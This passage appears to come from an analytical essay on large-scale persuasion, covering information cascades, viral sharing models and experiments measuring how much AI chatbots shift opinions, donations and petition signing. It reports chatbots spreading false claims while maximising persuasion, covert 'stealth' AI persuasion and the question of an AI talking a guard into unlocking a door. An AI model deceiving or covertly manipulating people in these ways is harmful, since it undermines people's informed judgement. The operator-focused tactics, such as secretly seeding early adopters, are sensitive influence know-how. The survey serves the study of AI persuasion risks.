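The chance that this copying leads to the right choice follows from the first two decisions. If the medicine is good, the probability that both people take it is

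p × [p + (1 − p)/2] = p(p + 1)/2 = 0.48.

The probability that both refuse it is (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 0.28. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases they make different choices, which cancel out, and the third person starts again as if nobody had gone before. These fresh starts don't favour either side, so the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.28), or in general

p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)] ≈ 0.63.

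A person who ignored everybody else would be right 60 per cent of the time, and a queue of a million people does barely better. If a thousand people had instead compared their hints and gone with the majority, they would almost certainly have been right. The copying also starts quickly, and the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1 per cent.

The outcome is unpredictable here because the first few hints and coin tosses are random. This randomness isn't chaos, because the early accidents fix the result within a few decisions and nothing amplifies them further. An advance prediction, made before anybody has chosen, can't do better than the odds above unless the forecaster knows the hints. An early-data prediction, made after watching the first few choices, is easy because the forecaster knows what everyone else will do once one choice is two ahead of the other.

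In the model, a persuader can have a lot of influence at the beginning. If the medicine is bad and nobody interferes, the queue ends up taking it about 37 per cent of the time. That rises to 81 per cent if a persuader secretly wins over the first person, and to 100 per cent if the persuader secretly wins over the first two. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly advise anyone who wants to introduce an innovation to concentrate on a community's early leaders, whom others copy because they tend to be well informed. People in a real community don't decide in such an orderly sequence, and the first to act are probably influential but not decisive.

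A persuader who starts a cascade this easily can also lose it quickly. However many people have joined, the cascade is based on the hints of the first few, so Bikhchandani and colleagues find that public information weaker than a single private hint can be enough to make people use their own hints again. When hints are right 75 per cent of the time, a line of 1,000 people is in the correct cascade about 81 per cent of the time. That rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public release of information during the line, and to 98 per cent with an average of ten. People who discovered that the persuader had paid the first two patients would likewise have no reason to keep copying them.

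An information cascade is easier to start than to rely on. It is a poor basis for a plan with many steps because a rival can undo it with one credible announcement, although the persuader can make announcements too.

The outcome also depends on how much each choice reveals. The patients had only two options, so each choice revealed very little. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one. Openly stated opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 should therefore be less prone to this kind of error than votes or purchases.

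### Sharing from person to person

Posts and rumours can spread without anyone weighing what others know. A sharing cascade is the chain of reposts that starts from one post. The usual model is a branching process, in which each person who shares the message leads a random number of others to share it. The average of that number is the reproduction number, R0, a term from the study of epidemics.

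One post leads to R0 further sharers on average, they lead to R0², and so on. If R0 is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, including the person who posted first, is

1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R0).

For the variance, think of a cascade as the first person plus a smaller cascade started by each direct sharer. The variance of the total then has two sources, the sizes of those smaller cascades and their number:

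Var(size) = R0 × Var(size) + Var(number of direct sharers) ÷ (1 − R0)².

If many followers each have a small, independent chance of sharing, the number of direct sharers follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, R0. Solving the equation gives

Var(size) = R0 ÷ (1 − R0)³.

At an R0 of 0.9, the average cascade has 10 people, with a standard deviation of 30. About 41 per cent of posts get no shares, and more than half of cascades contain only one or two people. A few very large cascades bring the average up to 10.

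If a persuader publishes 10,000 independent posts, the cascades from those posts will total 100,000 people on average, with a standard deviation of 30 × √10,000 = 3,000. That is 3 per cent of the expected total, compared with 300 per cent for a single post, although the persuader still can't predict which posts will do well.

Watts and colleagues recommend a similar strategy to advertisers, which they call big-seed marketing. The advertiser pays to reach a large audience and then makes sharing easy. Procter & Gamble started a detergent campaign with about 961,000 people. Its reproduction number was only 0.04, but sharing still added about 41,000 people. None of the campaigns that used the same sharing software had a reproduction number consistently above 1.

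When R0 is above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of people, but at an R0 of 1.1, a single post still dies out 82 per cent of the time because its first few readers happen not to share it. With twenty independent starting points, the chance that at least one takes off is 98 per cent. A persuader with a message that contagious could therefore be fairly sure of a large cascade without predicting how any one post will spread. Such messages are rare. Even an R0 of 0.9 is a generous estimate for most online content, since in the six settings covered by Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral*, only 1 to 6 per cent of adoptions happened more than one step from a starting point.

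In this model, how far one post spreads is mostly random, so it is hard to start a particular cascade and unwise to plan around one. Total reach across many posts is more predictable because the randomness in separate cascades averages out, but uncertainty about R0 remains however many posts there are.

### Where the averaging fails

Suppose the persuader with 10,000 posts believes that R0 is 0.9 when it is really 0.92. The average cascade then has 12.5 people and the total is 125,000, which is 25,000 more than the persuader predicted. That error is more than eight times the standard deviation of 3,000, and it would be just as large in proportion with a million posts. Small errors in R0 matter much less when R0 is further below 1. At an R0 of 0.5, the same error of 0.02 would change the total by only about 4 per cent, so a persuader who needs a dependable figure may prefer a less contagious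 message and a larger paid audience.

Watts and colleagues describe an advertising campaign that shows how large such errors can be. The agency JWT bought all the advertising space on the *Huffington Post* for a week and ran seven advertisements that readers could share. It paid for about 30,000 views and got nearly 189,000 more through sharing and free publicity, 140,000 of them for one advertisement. From the totals, Watts and colleagues estimated that this advertisement had a reproduction number of 0.97, while the other six ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. At 0.75, it would have drawn about 16,000 views in all instead of 144,000. Nothing suggests that the agency knew beforehand which advertisement would spread most. Watts and colleagues also mention a contest in which a roomful of experts failed to pick the most visited of 60 websites.

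R0 may even change while a single message spreads. In an appeal for the victims of Hurricane Katrina, each of the first six rounds of sharing had 68 to 99 per cent as many new participants as the round before.

Averaging also works less well when a few people do most of the spreading. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, studied diseases that spread too weakly to cause an epidemic. Unequal spreading leaves the average outbreak size unchanged but produces more isolated cases and more very large outbreaks.

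Sharing on Twitter is far more unequal than a Poisson distribution allows. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed about 7,700 cascades of tweets on Ireland's 2015 same-sex marriage referendum and 39,500 cascades of tweets with web links. A branching process fitted both sets fairly well, with reproduction numbers of 0.46 and 0.90. These are probably too high for ordinary posts, because the data left out tweets that nobody shared and the set with links over-represented large cascades.

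The number of direct sharers followed a power law with a cut-off, so very large numbers were rare but far more common than under a Poisson distribution. For the tweets with links, Gleeson and colleagues' fitted curve implies a variance of about 43, compared with 0.9 for a Poisson distribution. The higher variance raises the standard deviation of one cascade from 30 people to about 200, and that of the total for 10,000 posts from 3,000 to about 20,000. The average is still useful, but much less so. Without the cut-off, the variance of these power laws would be infinite, and uncertainty would no longer shrink with the square root of the number of posts.

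Shared shocks can do even more damage. Suppose R0 is 0.95 on quiet days and 0.85 on days when a big story takes up everyone's attention. Then 10,000 posts reach 200,000 people in all on a quiet day, but only about 67,000 on a busy one. Publishing more posts on the same day doesn't narrow that gap, because the news affects all of them at once. The persuader would have to forecast the news, spread the posts over many days, or test a few first.

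## Experiments in which AI tries to persuade one person

The formula N × δ from the model of separate decisions requires a value for δ, the average effect on each person reached. Researchers have measured δ by having AI systems argue one-on-one with tens of thousands of paid participants.

### The standard design

In most of these experiments, a participant first rates a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100. A computer then randomly assigns the participant to chat with an AI that argues for the statement or with one that discusses a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and comparing the two groups gives the average effect. The neutral chat is meant to isolate the effect of the argument, since ten minutes of typing to a machine might itself change people's mood or patience.

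The first rating makes the result much more precise, because most of the variation in final ratings comes from what people already thought. If ratings have a standard deviation σ, each group has n people, and the first and second ratings have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the measured effect is about

σ × √(1 − ρ²) × √(2/n).

With a standard deviation of 25 points and 1,000 people in each group, the error is 1.1 points if the researchers ignore the first rating. If they use it and the correlation is 0.9, the error falls to 0.5 points. Getting the error that low without the first rating would take about five times as many people. The operator who wants to make a planned tax two points more popular could detect that effect with about 2,000 participants.

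People who leave halfway can distort the result. If the chatbot annoys some participants so much that they quit before the second rating, those who remain will look easier to persuade than people in general. In the largest of these studies, 2 to 4 per cent left at that stage, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that those who left had not changed their minds.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

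That study was *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points.

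People who talked with GPT-4o moved about 3 points further than people who read a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies, but a gain of 3 points is easy to miss in a smaller experiment.

Larger models persuaded more, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that developers do afterwards, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were identical except for their post-training differed by 3.5 points in how much they persuaded.

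Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training of their own. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

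The reward model makes forecasts, but it doesn't have to plan the whole conversation, because the chatbot adjusts to feedback as it goes. The model helps choose one reply, and after the person answers, it uses that answer to judge the next set of drafts.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight strategies, and the best was to tell the model to present facts and evidence. This had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that human campaigners have used, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

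Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate, but instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

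The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects the falsehoods appear because a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

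The value of facts is less settled than these results suggest. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same fact-heavy instructions to newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall gain. The instructions helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20 to 11 percentage points. (These figures are changes in the share of people on the chatbot's side, so they aren't comparable with shifts on the 0–100 scale.)

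With plain instructions, GPT-5 often suggested actions, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these suggestions showed larger shifts. That may be because a chatbot suggests actions once the user seems convinced. Either way, a persuader can't assume that a technique tested on one model will work on another.

### AI against trained human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to compare AI with people who are good at persuasion. The study included 18,978 conversations, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The table gives each human group's effect relative to a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved people than that group did.

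| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their results then improved by about one point, which could be chance. No individual human's estimated effect was as large as the AI's.

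The AI's advantage was speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

If the AI had won because it predicted how each person would react, it should have kept some of its lead at 50 words a message, but it kept none. It won by supplying more material, which takes no special insight into the listener. The experiment may even overstate that advantage, because the software stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for an answer. A campaigner with prepared paragraphs would be faster than they were.

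Earlier reviews found AI and humans about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) combined 121 experiments on older kinds of AI and found no overall difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and estimated a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, although results varied a good deal between studies.

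Their search ended in May 2025, and seven of their twelve comparisons used a single written message, mostly from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Writing quickly is no advantage when each side sends one message of similar length. The older results may therefore be correct for those conditions and still be consistent with the AI's lead in live conversation.

### Does a donation count as acting against self-interest?

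In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The contest with the debaters doesn't test this prediction, since people lose nothing by agreeing with a statement. Another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to testing it, because participants could give away real money.

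The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They or an AI chatted by text with participants, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

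In a narrow financial sense, this counts against the prediction. The donors ended up poorer, and the AI clearly beat professionals who had worked for the same cause. But people who give to a children's charity usually want to help children, so the AI may only have shown them a way to do something they already valued. Narayanan and Kapoor regard even a £20 donation as a small sacrifice, and £1 is much less.

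A better test would ask people for an amount of money they would miss, or for something they would refuse on reflection, though the second request would be hard to justify ethically. The prediction has failed for small gifts but hasn't been tested for serious sacrifices, so it is still unknown whether an AI could talk a guard into unlocking a door.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and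 19.7 in the second.

Versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not tend to win more signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 combinations, a moderate correlation could still exist, but the second experiment found no clear correlation either. Of eight strategies, instructing the chatbot to use facts was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for the best strategy, which combined all the others.

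Opinions shifted mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign in a close election could therefore gain votes by getting its own supporters to turn out, without changing anyone's mind. Messages chosen for their effect on opinion might be the wrong ones for raising turnout, so the campaign would need to measure turnout itself. Signing is still a much smaller request than joining a crowd outside a parliament.

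### How steady the effect is

A persuader can do without forecasts only if the effect measured on one issue in one month is a good guide to the effect on other issues and in later months. The direction of the effect has been very consistent. In the contest with trained humans, the AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, and clearly more persuasive in 45 of the 49 groups of participants, which were defined by characteristics such as demographics and politics.

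The size of the effect has varied much more, as Lin and colleagues showed in a study of voters in three countries, published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 people in the United States before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

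The larger American effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, though the American effects were small compared with the others. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in Massachusetts a chatbot's effect on opinions about legalising psychedelic drugs also reached double digits. Perhaps Americans had heard more about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, so fewer of the chatbot's arguments were new to them. A campaign that took its estimate from Poland would have expected between two and seven times the effect it got in the American presidential race.

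Chen and colleagues found a similar mix of consistency and variation. On both issues they tested, Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok was generally the least. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average effect over four combinations of issue and side was 18.7 points, with a standard error of 5.1. This implies that the four effects had a standard deviation of roughly 5.1 × √4, or 10 points. That is more than half the average, though an estimate from four cases is rough.

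Much of the variation came from which side the chatbot took. Claude moved people 26 points when it argued for the more liberal position and 12 when it argued for the conservative one. Each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed, so the difference may come from the audiences rather than the arguments.

The model can also change. If an operator rents it from a developer, an update may make it several points more or less persuasive, as happened with GPT-4o.

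A persuader can therefore be fairly confident that a chatbot will move opinion in the intended direction, but has to measure the size of the effect again for each new issue, audience and model. Testing costs little compared with a campaign, since about 2,000 people are enough to measure the effect to within about a point. The persuader doesn't need to predict how public debate will go, unless debate changes the effect faster than anyone can repeat the test.

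### How long one conversation lasts

In two studies, most of the effect faded within a month. Participants who had talked with GPT-4o in the study of 707 issues still showed 36 to 42 per cent of it, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the study of voters. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but only about 50 people took part.

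The longest follow-up comes from the contest with trained humans. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

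If people lost 60 per cent of the remaining effect every month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months. The AI's 1.9 points are about 14 per cent of the original effect, so forgetting appears to slow down, although the figures come from different studies and models. The surviving effect also helps answer the common objection that participants only say what they think the researchers want to hear, since few people would keep doing that for ten months.

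An operator who wants a lasting change in average opinion would have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A campaign that wants to tip a vote will have a stronger effect on the day if it talks to voters shortly before, but the later it starts, the less time it has to test its messages and correct mistakes.

### Whether arguments backfire

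Even if an AI persuades people on average, some may move away from its position. No experiment can rule this out for a particular person, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. Researchers can only check whether any group moves away from the AI's position on average, and the most likely group is people who disagreed from the start.

People who initially disagreed with the AI moved the most. In the study of 707 issues, they moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone. In the contest with trained humans, 48 per cent of those who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Opponents do have more room to move, since someone who starts at 10 can rise much further than someone who starts at 90. But if opponents usually kept or hardened their views, their average change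 would be small or negative. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research without AI in which new information shifted people's attitudes in its direction largely regardless of their prior beliefs.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 people, found that a chatbot persuades less when people are told that it is trying to persuade them. But participants in the *Nature* study still moved towards the AI's candidate, even though they knew it would try to persuade them. The transparency study also measured people's anger and how much they held the attempt against its sponsor. An opinion scale can miss both reactions. For example, a person may accept a chatbot's argument about a tax but think worse of whoever paid for the chatbot.

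Chen and colleagues found smaller shifts in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted the user more. Arguing may have made the chatbot less persuasive, or resistant users may have given it more to rebut. Overall, the experiments show little sign that backlash in the person being persuaded makes the direction of the average effect unpredictable, though a small minority could still react badly without anyone noticing.

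### What the design leaves out

Participants in these experiments are paid to talk to the AI, but few people may otherwise choose to spend ten minutes debating tax with a chatbot. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one person in twenty has one, the population's average moves by half a point. A chatbot that tries to persuade people only when the subject comes up may seldom have the opportunity. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation.

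In the experiments described here, no one heard from both sides. In an election, as Vargiu and Nai point out, many contrasting messages compete for attention and people can ignore any of them. If two rival campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same voters, their effects might largely cancel. They might not cancel exactly, because some chatbots moved people much further in one direction than in the other, but none of these experiments tested this.

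Finally, the participants are strangers scattered across a country, so one person's conversation is very unlikely to affect another's answers. Among friends and family, a user who comes to like the planned tax could persuade a spouse, which would make the measured effect too small, or the spouse could talk the user out of it the same evening, which would make it too large. If many users discuss the same argument with one another, their reactions are also no longer independent, which makes the total effect harder to forecast.

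## Tests of targeting and of forecasting which messages work

A chatbot can shift average opinion even if its operator doesn't know which users will change their minds. In most experiments, targeting, which means predicting how each person will respond and choosing arguments to suit, adds little. A persuader gains more by finding a message that works well on everyone. If targeting multiplied the effect, any limit on predicting people would also limit influence over them.

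### When targeting can help

Targeting helps a campaign only if different messages work best for different people. Suppose message A moves younger voters by 6 points and older voters by 2, while message B moves them by 4 and 1. The two groups respond very differently, but A is better for both, so the campaign should send A to everyone. If B instead moved older voters by 4 points, and the groups were the same size, sending either message to everyone would have an average effect of 4 points. Sending A to younger voters and B to older voters would raise the average to 5.

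In general, if δₘ(x) is the average effect of message m on people with characteristics x, then

gain from targeting = average over x of [largest δₘ(x)] − largest [average over x of δₘ(x)].

Even a targeted campaign doesn't have to predict any one voter's reaction, because δₘ(x) is an average over everyone with those characteristics, but it does need more data. Dividing a sample into ten equal groups makes the typical error in each group's estimate about three times as large (√10), so the campaign is more likely to pick the wrong message for a group.

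Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested targeted messages about an immigration bill and a universal basic income. They tried the messages on a sample, then used machine learning to work out which message suited which kind of person. On average, the targeted messages had at least 70 per cent more effect than alternatives such as sending everyone the single best message. But most of that advantage came from one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment. MIT Sloan reports that targeting by several attributes at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, did no better than targeting by one. A campaign that knows which party a voter supports may therefore gain little from a more detailed profile.

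### What a chatbot gains from knowing its listener

In the British study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of giving a chatbot personal information. The simplest was to tell it the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for holding it. The second was to train the chatbot on past conversations, plus those answers and nine other facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. The third used the same information in the reward model that chose between draft replies. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point, while the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points.

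Chatbots may still gain from adapting to people, since every chatbot in the study could read what the participant typed and respond to it. The 0.43 points are the additional effect of personal information, and someone arguing about a tax usually reveals the relevant objections anyway.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* tested single written messages, where personal information might be more useful than in a conversation because the AI has no chance to adapt. Messages that GPT-4 wrote using accurate political and demographic facts about the reader persuaded no better than its best untargeted message.

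The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant came to agree more with the opponent were 81 per cent higher than when two people debated without it. The odds were 22 per cent higher than that same baseline when GPT-4 lacked the information, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the information did not detectably help human debaters.

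The original article also concluded that GPT-4 persuaded better with the information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The personalised version's odds were 49 per cent higher than the ordinary version's, but the confidence interval ran from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher. The debates therefore show that a personalised GPT-4 beat ordinary people, but not how much the personalisation contributed.

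The study had only 150 debates in each AI condition, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none, whereas the British study could detect a benefit of less than half a point. The formats also differed. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it couldn't win by supplying many facts. Choosing the right point for the listener may matter more when there is room for only one. Both explanations may be right, since a small benefit that grows somewhat in short exchanges would fit both studies.

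A message tailored to the wrong kind of reader can do worse than one that isn't tailored. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the reader, appeals tailored to a different kind of reader, and generic appeals. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two studies, while wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both. If personal data are out of date or come from guesswork, a generic message may be safer.

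### Matching messages to personality

Other researchers have matched messages to personality traits. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit traits such as extraversion influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found a consistent but rather small benefit across four studies. Its simulation implied that matching political advertisements to personality would persuade about 2,490 more people per 100,000 than a typical mismatch.

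That figure would be large enough to decide many elections, but it comes from people's ratings of how persuasive they found an advertisement, and people can rate an advertisement highly without changing their vote. It also compares matched advertisements with mismatched ones, which makes personalisation look better than a comparison with a good generic message would. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalysed data from a study of this kind and found that the advertisements differed from one another far more than the matched and mismatched versions did. A campaign with those advertisements would have gained more by dropping the weak ones than by matching each to a personality.

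Matz and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They selected audiences that were probably extraverted or introverted, for example, based on the pages people had liked, and wrote different advertisements for each. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew about 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones.

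Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Within each audience, Facebook's software chooses which users see an advertisement, partly by estimating who will respond. If it showed the matching version to people who were already more likely to buy, that version would sell more even if its wording made no difference. The results therefore can't show how much of the increase came from matching the advertisements to personality.

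It may not matter to a persuader who only wants sales whether the wording or the delivery software produced them. The software uses feedback on a large scale to find receptive people, observing who clicks and adjusting delivery in response. But a large relative increase in sales can still be tiny in absolute terms. If one viewer in 10,000 would buy the product anyway, 50 per cent more purchases means one extra sale per 20,000 viewers.

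### How much political advertisements differ

Campaigns have more to gain from targeting political advertisements if audiences respond to them very differently. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such differences in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The 49 advertisements had small average effects, which varied little with the audience, the sender, the tone or the state of the race. Seven advertisements that they tested at several points in the campaign had similar effects each time. A result measured in June should therefore still be useful to a persuader in October.

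A larger collection of experiments found differences that matter more to campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. About half a million people watched either one of 617 advertisements or an unrelated public service video. Swayable shared every eligible experiment, so campaigns couldn't withhold poor results.

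The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After removing the variation due to sampling error, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the advertisements' true effects had standard deviations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. These standard deviations are small on a 100-point scale, which fits with what Coppock and colleagues found. But they are about half as large as the average effect, so a good advertisement can easily have one and a half times the effect of an average one.

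### Guessing which message will work

A campaign could benefit from these differences without testing if someone could recognise the better messages. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to try. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the professionals judged 172 messages on 21 issues and did no better than members of the public. Neither group did much better than chance. Stafford adds that the professionals didn't agree with one another either, so a shared mistaken theory doesn't explain their poor results.

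Rules about what makes a good advertisement do little better. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate each advertisement on features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. They then made 39 comparisons of whether a feature went with larger effects across different elections. Features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, and only pushiness had a statistically significant effect in the same direction each time. It improved how favourably people saw the candidate, but not how they intended to vote. Together, the main features accounted for between none and about a third of the variation in effects (adjusted R² of 0 to 0.34).

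Experts do better in some fields. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. The forecasts correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects. An expert's ranking of messages may therefore be useful even when the predicted effect sizes are wrong.

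### Testing ten messages

Suppose the operator who wants to make a planned tax more popular has ten messages and doesn't know which is best. They show each one to 500 people, measure those people's opinions before and after, and keep the message with the best result. If the standard deviation is 25 points and the correlation between the two ratings is 0.9, as before, the typical error in each message's result (s) is about 0.5 points.

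The operator doesn't need a comparison group to rank the messages, because it would be the same for all ten. If the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the winning message beats a randomly chosen one by an average of

gain = 1.54 × τ² ÷ √(τ² + s²).

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The table uses the spread of advertisements' true effects in the 2020 presidential race, where it was small, and in 2018, where it was much larger. All figures are in percentage points.

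| | Effects differ little | Effects differ much |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation of true effects (τ) | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Real gain from using the winner | 0.24 | 2.2 |
| Gain if the operator knew the best message | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| Apparent gain in the test | 0.90 | 2.4 |

When the messages' effects differ a lot, testing nearly doubles the average effect, from 2.3 points to 4.5, and captures about 95 per cent of the possible gain. When they differ little, testing raises the effect by about 30 per cent and captures only half of the possible gain. In that case, the winning message would appear 0.9 points better than average, but most of that lead is luck, and a second test would usually show a much smaller one. The real gain is 0.24 points, and showing each message to 5,000 people would raise it to 0.41.

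At no stage does the operator need a theory of why the winner works, only a public that responds roughly as the sample did.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated what such tests would be worth to a campaign for the US Senate. They assumed that ordinary advertising costs $200 per vote gained, each advertisement costs $15,000 to make and each test participant costs $2.50. A campaign with $5 million would win about 25,000 votes without testing and 15,000 more with it. One with $1 million would win about 5,000 without testing and 1,600 more with it. The best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 per cent of the budget on making and testing alternative advertisements. Testing therefore favours rich campaigns, though AI may weaken that advantage by writing text messages for almost nothing. The operator's test of ten messages would cost $12,500 at $2.50 per participant.

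The simulation assumes that every advertisement loses the same proportion of its effect between the survey and the election. If some fade faster than others, the one that does best in the survey could have less effect on polling day than a slower-fading rival. Hewitt and colleagues were somewhat reassured by earlier experiments that tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, because those that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time. Their archive, however, contains only advertisements for Democratic or left-leaning campaigns.

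### Language models as forecasters

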